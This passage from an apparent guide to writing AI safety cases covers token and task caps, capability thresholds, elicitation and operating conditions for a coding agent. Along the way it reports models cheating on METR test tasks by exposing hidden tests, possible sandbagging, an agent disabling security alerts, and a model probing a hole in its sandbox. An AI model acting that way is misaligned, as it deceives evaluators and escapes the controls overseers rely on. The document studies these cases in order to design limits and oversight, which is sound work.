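Cyber tests are closer to the harm in the coding agent's safety case. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes its private hacking exercises, run with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average, which an amateur could easily afford. AISI cautions that its samples were too small for precise success rates, and that results from METR suggest the gains may not continue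 on all software-engineering tasks.

A later AISI analysis, *More compute, more capability*, measures how long a cyber task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the strongest models, that length was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The coding agent's tests stopped at 20 million, so they would not have detected the ability to complete this attack in any model AISI tested.

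The gains from larger token budgets vary a lot by type of task. McFadyen and colleagues found that on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. Raising the SWE-Bench Pro budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. But all ten models they tested on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

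The coding agent's ordinary work of fixing bugs and adding features is more like SWE-Bench Pro, while the attack the company wants to rule out is more like the hacking exercises. A much larger token budget would probably make the agent much better at attacking but only slightly better at its ordinary work, so the company can keep a fairly low cap without losing much. If the agent's scores on ordinary programming tests stay flat as the budget grows, the company should be wary of concluding that extra tokens don't matter.

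### Why a per-task cap doesn't limit the total

If the coding agent's 50 copies can share their work, the relevant budget is their combined billion tokens. AISI roughly estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. The relationship is loose, and AISI has checked it only for cyber and software tasks. Still, raising the budget from 20 million tokens to a billion could let the agent carry out attacks that would take a skilled person several days or more, rather than some hours. In one test AISI mentions, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software, a job that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

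Fifty short runs aren't equivalent to one long run, though. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, and it made some of the newest models worse at mathematics. Complex work seems to need a single run that is long enough to make real progress. Copies that can read each other's notes can come closer to matching a long run, because each can continue from where another stopped. Unless the company has evidence that the copies can't do this effectively, it should assume that a billion tokens shared among them are as good as a single billion-token run.

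A billion tokens is also only what the 50 copies can use at one time. If a full-size task takes eight hours, each copy can finish three a day, and the group can use 3 billion tokens a day. Over the six months the safety case covers, that comes to about 27,000 tasks and 540 billion tokens. The draft permits all of it because neither of its compute limits caps total use over a period.

One solution is to test the agent with a billion tokens per problem. At the Opus price above, this would cost about $850 per attempt, or $51,000 for the 60 test problems, which a company running 50 agents around the clock can afford. But if the agent succeeded, the inability argument would no longer hold. A cheaper solution is to keep the tasks separate, so that no attack can use more than the 20 million tokens already tested.

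Separation needs a careful definition because all the copies work on the same software and will inevitably read code that other copies wrote. The clause below makes an exception for code that an engineer has reviewed and merged, on the assumption that the engineer would notice working notes for an attack. It also limits the number of tasks, since separate attempts can still succeed by luck. The limit of 10,000 is an example, and the right number depends on the success rate per attempt that the company can rule out.

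1. "Tokens" means all tokens that the model reads or writes, including reasoning and cached input. The company counts them in the same way as in the capability tests. Tokens used by the separate monitoring model do not count.
2. These limits apply to all use of the agent on the company's software, including subagents, retries and failed runs.
3. No task may use more than 20 million tokens.
4. Two tasks count as one if either receives anything the agent wrote in the other, except code that an engineer has reviewed and merged. Tasks whose copies can exchange messages or files also count as one.
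5. No more than 50 instances of the model, including subagents, may run at the same time.
6. The agent may start no more than 10,000 tasks between 1 November 2026 and 30 April 2027, and may use no more than 200 billion tokens in that period.
7. A task stops when it reaches its token limit. Nobody may raise any of these limits until the company has revised and approved the safety case.

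## State the capability limits

The coding agent's specification now caps tokens, copies and tasks, but it doesn't limit how capable the agent may be. It only identifies the version that the company tested. Suppose an engineer finds a better prompt that brings the agent much closer to writing a working attack on an unknown flaw. The version hasn't changed and the agent is still within every compute limit, but the safety case may no longer hold. The company needs to state the level of ability at which its argument fails, in terms that let someone notice when the agent reaches it.

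Developers and regulators state capability limits in four ways. They describe a level of harm, set a test score, specify how long a human would need for the tasks the model can complete, or compare it with a named model.

### Described levels of harm

Most thresholds in company frameworks are descriptions of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with tools reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits of "all severity levels" for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

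Testers can show that a model has passed this level by getting it to produce the exploits, but showing that a model is below it is harder because nobody has specified how many count as "many" or which systems are "critical".

Companies also describe similar harms differently. METR collected these biological and chemical thresholds in December 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its row is an example of how a threshold can be written and may not match the current policy.

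| Threshold | Whom the model would help | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | They can create known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None stated | They can make or obtain weapons and deploy them |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

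A model that helps a science graduate make a known toxin, but doesn't help release it, would cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which depends on how many attackers there are and how much damage they would do, so whether a model crosses it could change even if the model doesn't. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline of 2021, which prevents it from comparing each new model with the previous one and concluding every time that the new one adds very little.

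OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement looks easier to measure. One way for a model to reach it is to bring about a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, which can be checked from dates. But the faster pace has to last for several months, so the company would find out only after it had been over the limit for that long. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is another description rather than something measurable.

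*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, goes further. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign this EU code must define their risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and the tiers must be "measurable". The glossary doesn't define that word, and Measure 3.4 lets companies express their risk estimates in purely qualitative terms such as "moderate" or "critical", so a company could presumably argue that a panel of experts is a way of measuring. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. The AI Office could read "measurable" strictly and require each tier to have a named test and a result that counts as reaching it, or read it loosely and accept nearly any description.

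The 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised OpenAI's thresholds, especially those for cybersecurity. It also complained that the framework contained almost nothing about the tests behind the thresholds and that OpenAI hadn't worked out how it would respond to a Critical model. These issues became a practical problem in August 2026.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

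On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but has no separate rule for a model that might be Critical. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and continued the rest under closer monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown rather than a halt.

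OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer output tokens, and found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

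This is strong evidence, and the decision looks right, but the evidence doesn't match the threshold word for word. The expert tests covered one browser and one operating system, which is not "many", and OpenAI didn't explain which of the systems were "critical" or how the results related to "all severity levels". The opening summary also replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy. The perfect benchmark score was the clearest number available, but it did little to settle whether the model met the threshold. Another company with the same results and wording could have argued that its model was still at High.

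An inability argument for Astra would have failed on 7 August, the date of the first announcement. But under a specification that permits use "until the model reaches the Critical level", staff could have kept using the model for another 25 days, until the second announcement on 1 September. A safer wording permits use only while the company can rule out that level.

Astra also reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's European framework describes much the same abilities. Measure 4.1 of the EU code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI presumably needs a new tier above these two. OpenAI had already promised on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to revise the Preparedness Framework to suit future models.

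### Test scores

A score is the easiest kind of limit to check, since someone can run the test and compare the result with the limit. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks more than most other developers. xAI's framework refers to "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize", and "may" leaves the company a lot of freedom.

A benchmark score may stop tracking the harm it is meant to limit. Once a model scores 100%, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the test can't distinguish it from a stronger model. Contamination matters less when a score sets a limit than when it promotes a model, because an inflated score makes the limit trigger too early. But suspected contamination also gives a developer a respectable reason to dismiss a score it doesn't like. OpenAI was right to build a new test for Astra.

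On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI considers perplexity the nearest thing to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. OpenAI would combine it with other tests and left the exact threshold open (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

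Perplexity would be a poor limit for the coding agent. Developers calculate it on a fixed body of text, so it wouldn't change if the company gave the agent a fuzzer or a larger token budget. It might work for comparing successive models in training.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR measures models by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains. A model might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled person ten hours.

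METR has used time horizons in its safety judgements. It called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5, partly because the newer model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A specification could set a limit on this measure, for example by requiring a time horizon under six hours.

The measure worked much less well for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR (2026) found that the model cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method. In one task, Sol hid code in its practice submissions to expose the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

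METR's standard method treats cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Without the cheating attempts, the estimate rises to 71 hours and the interval widens to 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

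Suppose a specification had limited Sol to a time horizon of 24 hours. Sol would comply under the standard method, although the interval extends well past the limit, and would far exceed the limit under either of the other methods. A four-hour limit would have given a clear result, since Sol exceeds it under all three methods. A limit above 16 hours is also nearly impossible to check, because The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection would take a person that long or longer.

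A limit in hours therefore has to name the set of tasks, the success rate and the treatment of cheating. It should also apply to the upper end of the confidence interval, because the company wants to know how capable the model could be. METR's treatment of cheating is sensible for its own purpose, since a model that reads the answer in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the coding agent's company wants to rule out the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Breaking into the test environment is evidence of that ability, so the company should count such attempts as successes.

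A 50% success rate is also a strange standard for preventing disasters, since a single success could be enough to cause one. If each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours still completes about one in 17 tasks that are 32 hours long. The company's specification allows 10,000 tasks, so a model can be well within a limit on its 50% time horizon and still succeed at something much harder.

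In the end METR relied on judgement for Sol. It used other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Comparison with a named model

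A company can also require that a new model be no more dangerous than one it already knows. Samwald and colleagues set out a detailed version in Appendix 2.2 of the Code. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- On relevant light-weight benchmarks, the model's scores "are all lower than or equal to" those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
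- The company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tools, safeguards or the like that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

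A single higher score should be enough to fail the comparison, but the Code lets companies disregard minor improvements that don't materially raise the risk. Companies have a reason to use that exception, because a model that passes for a given risk doesn't need outside evaluators for it, and a model that passes for every risk is exempt from six-monthly report updates.

Small allowances can add up if each new model becomes the reference for the next. If a company disregards a two-point gain each time, the tenth model could score 20 points above the original without having failed any comparison. Appendix 2.2 asks for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when the reference model or the measurements are uncertain, but keeping the same reference model throughout is a simpler protection.

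OpenAI said in August that it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for "models of Sol capability or higher", but it didn't name a test of Sol's capability. A small model trained specially for hacking might be better than Sol at writing exploits and worse at everything else. Whether the rule covers that model depends on whether it has to match Sol on average or in any one skill. This affects how much compute OpenAI uses, because it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers.

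On 7 August, OpenAI extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitoring covered all internal deployments of frontier models that use tools. For those deployments, staff no longer have to decide whether the model is as capable as Sol.

The coding agent's company could write its own limit in any of the four forms:

| Form | Possible wording | What would show that the agent had exceeded it |
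|---|---|---|
| Described level | It cannot produce a working attack on an unknown flaw in widely used server software | One such attack, in a test or in use |
| Test score | It solves none of the 60 test problems | One solved problem |
| Task length | It completes fewer than half of the hacking tasks that take an expert two hours | A success rate of 50% or more on those tasks |
| Named model | It scores no higher than last year's agent on any of four hacking tests | A higher score on any one of them |

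Only a description of the dangerous capability states what the company fears, but once someone can show a working attack, it is too late for that limit to help. The specification should include both the description and at least one measured limit, and the safety case should explain why the measurement would give a warning before such an attack is possible.

### A score depends on how the testers ran the model

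A measured limit can be badly wrong without good elicitation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a clear example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by experimenting. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on the same day.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed the history when it grew too long. A specification that limited Astra to 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have been met with one harness and broken with the other.

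More computation doesn't explain the gap. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost $26,000. Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none".

OpenAI had found the same effect in its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and condensed histories, which it already used in its own products.

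This makes comparisons with named models easy to get wrong. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. A company that compares its new agent with last year's results has to run both agents in the same set-up, and preferably in the best one available for each.

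ARC Prize has a good reason to keep its Standard harness, because it gives every developer's model the same treatment. But the company with the coding agent needs to know what the agent can do in the best set-up that any user will give it, so the higher score is the relevant one. Developers' incentives also depend on the test. OpenAI wanted Sol to do well at puzzle games, so it looked for settings that were limiting the model's performance. A developer has much less reason to look for them in a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score is convenient.

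Appendix 3.2 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk that a test understates a model's ability. Examples include changing the compute available during the test, the rate limits, the scaffolding and the tools, as well as fine-tuning the model and improving the prompts. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and must match the model's expected use, including equivalent scaffolding and tools. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

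For the coding agent, the likely misuser is an employee who knows the company's software, has every tool in the deployed version and can spend weeks refining prompts. Trying each problem once with a standard prompt doesn't test what that person could get the agent to do. Testers should also remove refusals where they can, because an agent that declines to write an exploit may still be capable of writing one. OpenAI reported Astra's exploit results with the access it plans to give defenders, which is less restricted than the ordinary product.

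A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI requires an elicitation method that overcomes this or, failing that, a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment, so sandbagging is plausible.

Even excellent elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, while a capability limit is a claim about the upper bound. The safety margin has to cover the difference between the capability elicited and the most the model can do.

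### Setting the safety margin

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a safety margin that accounts for improvements in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, and possible safeguard failures. It doesn't give a number for the margin or a method for calculating one.

The coding agent's main result is that it solved none of the 60 hard problems. That result can't supply a margin, because an agent that is hopeless at the problems and one that nearly solves them both score zero. The company needs an easier test on which the agent sometimes succeeds. Suppose it collects 100 problems that involve known flaws in smaller programs, and runs a dozen other models on both sets. None of the models that score below 40% on the easier set solves a hard problem, and some of those above 40% do. The company takes 40% as the score at which its argument fails, then subtracts an allowance for each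 thing that could go wrong:

| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Score at which the argument fails | 40 |
| Sampling error with 100 problems | −8 |
| Prompts and tools better than the testers found | −6 |
| Improvement in users' methods over six months | −4 |
| Limit | 22 |

With 100 problems and a true success rate of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 points, so a 95% interval extends about 8 points on each side. The allowance for better prompts is six points because three weeks of elicitation work raised the agent's score from 12% to 18%, and the company assumes that a determined employee could gain as much again. The last allowance is small because the specification already fixes the model version, tools and scaffolding. It is also the least certain of the three, and a company with no record of how its users improve would have to guess.

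The company also accounts for a possible safeguard failure by testing at 40 million tokens per problem, twice the permitted 20 million. Mistakes of that size have happened, as with the pricing error in FrontierMath Erdős.

At 40 million tokens, the agent scores 18%, four points under the limit. The specification can now include a clause such as this: "The company will stop using the agent if it scores above 22% on the 100-problem set, or solves any of the 60 hard problems by any means, at 40 million tokens per problem and with all deployed tools." The test report would record the prompts, the harness and its settings so a later tester can use the same setup or a better one.

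Simply adding the allowances is cautious because it assumes that everything goes wrong at once. The margin covers only errors in estimating the agent's ability, not luck over thousands of attempts, so the specification also needs the cap on tasks.

The 40% is the weakest number because it depends on a dozen models, and the coding agent may have an unusual mix of skills that lets it solve a hard problem at a lower score than any of them. If the true figure were 35%, the limit would be 17% and the agent would already be over it. The company could use 400 easier problems instead of 100, which would halve the sampling error and raise the limit by about four points. It should set the 40% and the allowances before it tests the agent, because a manager who has already seen the 18% can easily find reasons why 35% is too strict.

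## State the operating conditions

The coding agent's specification now fixes its token budget, its version and the test score at which the company must stop using it, but contains very little about the setting in which the agent operates. An engineer could give the agent a password to the company's production servers without exceeding any limit, because granting that access wouldn't use tokens or change a test score.

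### A checklist of conditions

Nine conditions matter in most agent deployments. The table pairs each one with the nearest item in Appendix 1.3.3 of the EU Code, which lists 13 affordances and other possible sources of risk.

| Condition | What the specification has to fix | Nearest item in the Code's list |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every program, service and other AI model the agent can call | Access to tools, computational power or physical systems |
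| Network access | The addresses it can reach, directly or through another machine | None |
| Permissions | What it may read, change, delete and approve, and whose credentials it holds | None |
| Users | Who may give it instructions | Number of business users and end-users |
| Human oversight | Who checks what, when and for how long | Level of human oversight |
| Run length | The longest time from start to forced stop | None |
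| Memory between runs | What survives from one run to the next | None |
| Copies | How many run at once and whether they can communicate | Scalability; interactions with other AI systems |
| Attacker | The skill, money, time and starting access the safeguards are meant to withstand | Offence-defence balance, including the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors |

Four of the nine conditions have no item of their own in the Code's list. That isn't really a fault, because the list is explicitly non-exhaustive and meant to help companies find risks. Another item, a lack of infrastructure security, also partly covers network access. But a writer who covered only the 13 items could leave out four conditions that an agent's safety case often relies on. The items also have no units or values. "Level of human oversight", for example, is a reminder to consider oversight but doesn't specify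 a level.

Some of the remaining items are facts to consider, such as how vulnerable the surrounding environment is. The release and distribution strategy matters more, because the company can't enforce any of the nine conditions on outsiders who hold the model's weights.

A specification should list permissions on their own line, because companies often rely on instructions instead. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Clearer wording might have helped, but the agent could only make this mistake because it had permission to disable the alerts. The specification should therefore record everything the agent is technically able to do, including actions it has been told not to take.

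Instructions are even less reliable on long runs, where OpenAI's models were worse at remembering them, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Some agents now act on their own for hours, days or weeks, and a series of steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. An agent that keeps working also has more chances to get past a barrier. One OpenAI model, which the company later paused, spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (its isolated environment). A 30-minute limit on runs might have stopped it, unless it could save its notes and continue in the next run.

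Network access is easy to underestimate because permitted services have their own connections. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, lets customers list the internet domains its coding agents may reach. It warns that every listed service extends an agent's reach, since an agent that takes over the service can use its connections. The package server in the first section's example provided this kind of indirect access.

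### What automated vehicles can teach

Makers of automated driving systems also state the conditions they designed each system for, because one that works on a dry motorway may be useless on a snowy country lane. These conditions are called the operational design domain. The definition in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, includes the environment, geography, time of day, and features of the road and traffic.

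UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, combines such a domain with rules for leaving it. The original 2020 version allowed the system to drive at up to 60 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. Within these bounds, the manufacturer declares the other conditions, such as weather.

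If the car will leave the domain at a point known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires it to ask the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop before that point if the driver did nothing. For unplanned exits, such as those caused by roadworks or sudden heavy rain, the car must make the request when it detects the cause. In both cases the request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request began.

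Much of this would work for an AI agent. The company can state its conditions as numbers and lists, and decide beforehand what happens when one fails. The two kinds of exit also apply. If a manager plans to connect the coding agent to the internet, the company can stop the agent beforehand and revise the safety case. But a firewall can fail without warning, so the company needs a rule for that already in place.

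A lane-keeping system is also not allowed to switch on outside its domain. GitLab's sandbox for its coding agents restricts the network and the files an agent can write to, but it needs certain software and privileges on the machine. If these are missing, GitLab's default, by contrast, is to run the job without the sandbox and log a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can choose a setting that makes the job fail instead. GitLab notes that even this setting can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own software image, because the check relies on finding a particular program in the image. A safety case that relies on the sandbox should require the stricter setting and either exclude custom images or examine them separately.

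Other parts of the comparison don't hold up so well:

- Sensors can measure speed and rain, but the inputs to a general-purpose model are mostly requests in ordinary language. No instrument can reliably tell a request to find a bug for repair from a request to find one for an attack. The writer can list the permitted addresses and files exactly, but probably not the permitted purposes.
- The driver is sitting in the car. The engineers responsible for an agent may be asleep, and they could need hours to understand what 50 copies have been doing.
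- A stationary car is usually safer than one driving outside its domain. An agent that stops halfway through changing a customer database may leave the database unusable, so the company has to design a safe stopping point.
- A car doesn't search for gaps in the crash barrier. A capable agent may look for ways around its restrictions, and its users or outside attackers may help it.

The last difference matters most for a safety case. A carmaker can treat the boundary of the domain as independent of the car and measure how often cars cross it. Whether an agent's boundary holds depends partly on how capable the agent is, so evidence about the boundary can go out of date when the model improves.

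### Turn a vague condition into a usable one

Suppose the coding agent's draft specification contains the sentence "Engineers oversee the agent's work." A single engineer could satisfy it by glancing at a dashboard once a week. The writer can make the condition usable by stating who checks the work, what they look at, when, for how long, and what happens if nobody does it. The revised condition might be: "An engineer who did not request the change reads all of it, for at least 30 minutes, before merging it into the shared code. A change that nobody has read is not merged." Two people with the same records should then be able to agree on whether the company met the condition.

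The condition also determines how many reviewers the company needs. The specification allows 10,000 tasks in six months, or about 80 per working day. At 30 minutes each, reviewing the code takes 40 hours of work a day. If an engineer can read carefully for four hours a day, the company needs ten of them. With only five, it has to cut the number of tasks to 5,000 or justify a shorter review.

Thirty minutes is too long for a one-line fix. The company might prefer a minimum time per hundred lines, but it would then need evidence on how quickly its engineers can read code and still notice a planted flaw.

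The same approach works for attackers. "Secure against outside attackers" could refer to a bored teenager or a foreign intelligence service. Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, companies must name the attackers that their security is meant to stop, including "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as operations by non-state actors who:

- are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
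- spend several months, and up to €1 million in total, on the operation;
- already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target organisation.

A company could test its system against this definition by hiring a team of about that size, giving it a similar budget and seeing whether the team gets in. If "several months" means six, the budget comes to less than €17,000 per person per month, much of which would go on pay. But "several months" could also mean three or nine, which is a large difference, so the specification should state a figure.

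The Code's definition doesn't limit how much help attackers can get from AI. At the Claude Opus price used earlier, $85 per 100 million tokens, an attacker could buy more than 100 billion tokens for $100,000. Ten professionals with that much assistance may get as much done as a considerably larger team without it. A writer who adopts the definition should also state which models and how many tokens the attackers are assumed to have.

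The Code also uses it only for security against theft, leaks and unauthorised access, so it doesn't describe an ordinary user who asks the model for help with a crime. The Code requires companies to consider insiders, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models with access to sensitive resources, but it gives no figures for their skill, time or money. For the coding agent, an employee with a valid account is a more obvious danger than a gang with a million euros, and the company has to write its own description of that employee.

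### How OpenAI's conditions change by stage

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

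Some of the guidelines are specific enough to check. Developers should store records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter, such as write-once storage. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training might then teach the model to hide that reasoning. Several senior managers should review the safety case, and according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, each should be able to veto the run.

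Other guidelines omit the numbers needed to apply them. Developers should "invest heavily" in sandboxes, as The Indian Express paraphrases it, and set thresholds for how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, but IT之家 doesn't give the length. OpenAI had stated a related condition more exactly in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that teams were expected to pause the affected activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. Leaving the numbers open is understandable in guidelines meant for many companies, but each company would have to fill them in before using the guidelines in a safety case.

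OpenAI's account of its own practice, published in November, covers deployment as well as training. OpenAI describes three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one:

| Stage | Stated conditions | How exact they are |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No live internet access during frontier training; sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary around the whole cluster | The internet condition is exact |
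| Internal deployment | Employees use the model for practical work; monitoring covers every deployment with tools | The monitoring condition is exact about coverage, but the permitted access is broad |
| External deployment | The model becomes available "more broadly"; monitoring covers "most" settings | Neither phrase sets a limit |

IT之家 reports from the same post that during internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A safety case that depends on isolation therefore can't carry over from research to internal deployment. OpenAI relies more there on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) and on monitoring and other system controls. These need different evidence, and even evidence from internal use may not be enough for a public release. OpenAI warns in its paper on measuring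 alignment that internal use reflects its researchers' workflows, so the findings "may not generalize to other deployment settings".

After release, customers control some of the operating conditions. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent enforces user-controlled limits on file and network access. To argue that the agent is safe because it has no network connection, OpenAI would have to prevent users from turning one on or show that the agent is also safe with one.

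Conditions can also differ within a stage. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra or cyber capabilities. Focusing security this way is sensible, but the specification then has to define which work counts. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is less precise. Its risk assessment applies to models deployed externally "and in some cases internally", in connection with risks from circumventing oversight, but the framework doesn't define those cases.

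"No live internet access" is the clearest condition in any of these documents. OpenAI says it believes this is "the responsible approach", which is weaker than a commitment never to train a frontier model online. The condition also rules out only live access. Under the September guidelines, developers should attack-test every service a model could access during training, such as an internet cache, so a model in training may be able to read stored copies of web pages.

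The coding agent's draft uses the same phrase, but it isn't strict enough for this agent. The safety case depends on the agent being unable to look up the missing parts of an attack. The agent could read an internal copy of a public database of software flaws without a live connection, and that copy would contain many of those parts.

### A conditions clause for the coding agent

The clause below restricts the agent to a temporary machine and its own branch, a separate copy of the code that other people don't depend on, so the company can safely stop a task at any moment and lose only that task. The time limit is ten hours because 20 million tokens take about nine hours at the rate used earlier.

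The company doesn't claim that its safeguards would withstand the ten professionals in the Code's definition, since it has no evidence for that. Its claim does cover outsiders who plant instructions in material the agent will read, such as a bug report, because they need neither an account nor much money.

1. Tools: the agent may use the command line, text editor and test programs on the machine image (the saved copy of all its software) that the company used in the capability tests. It may not install other software or call another AI model.
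2. Network: the agent's machine may connect only to the model server and the code repository. It may not reach any other address inside or outside the company, or any stored copy of web pages, attack code or flaw databases.
3. Permissions: the agent may read one repository and write to its own branch. It may not merge code, hold credentials for any other system or change the settings that enforce this clause.
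4. Users: only the 40 engineers on the approved list may give the agent tasks, each from a personal account.
5. Oversight: an engineer who did not request the change reads all of it, for at least 30 minutes, before merging it. Changes that nobody has read stay out.
6. Run length: a task ends ten hours after it starts, including any time spent waiting, or when it reaches its token limit.
7. Memory: at the end of each task, the company saves the logs where the agent cannot read them and erases the machine. Nothing else passes to a later task except code that an engineer has reviewed and merged.
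8. Copies: the compute limit of 50 instances applies. Instances working on different tasks may not exchange messages or files.
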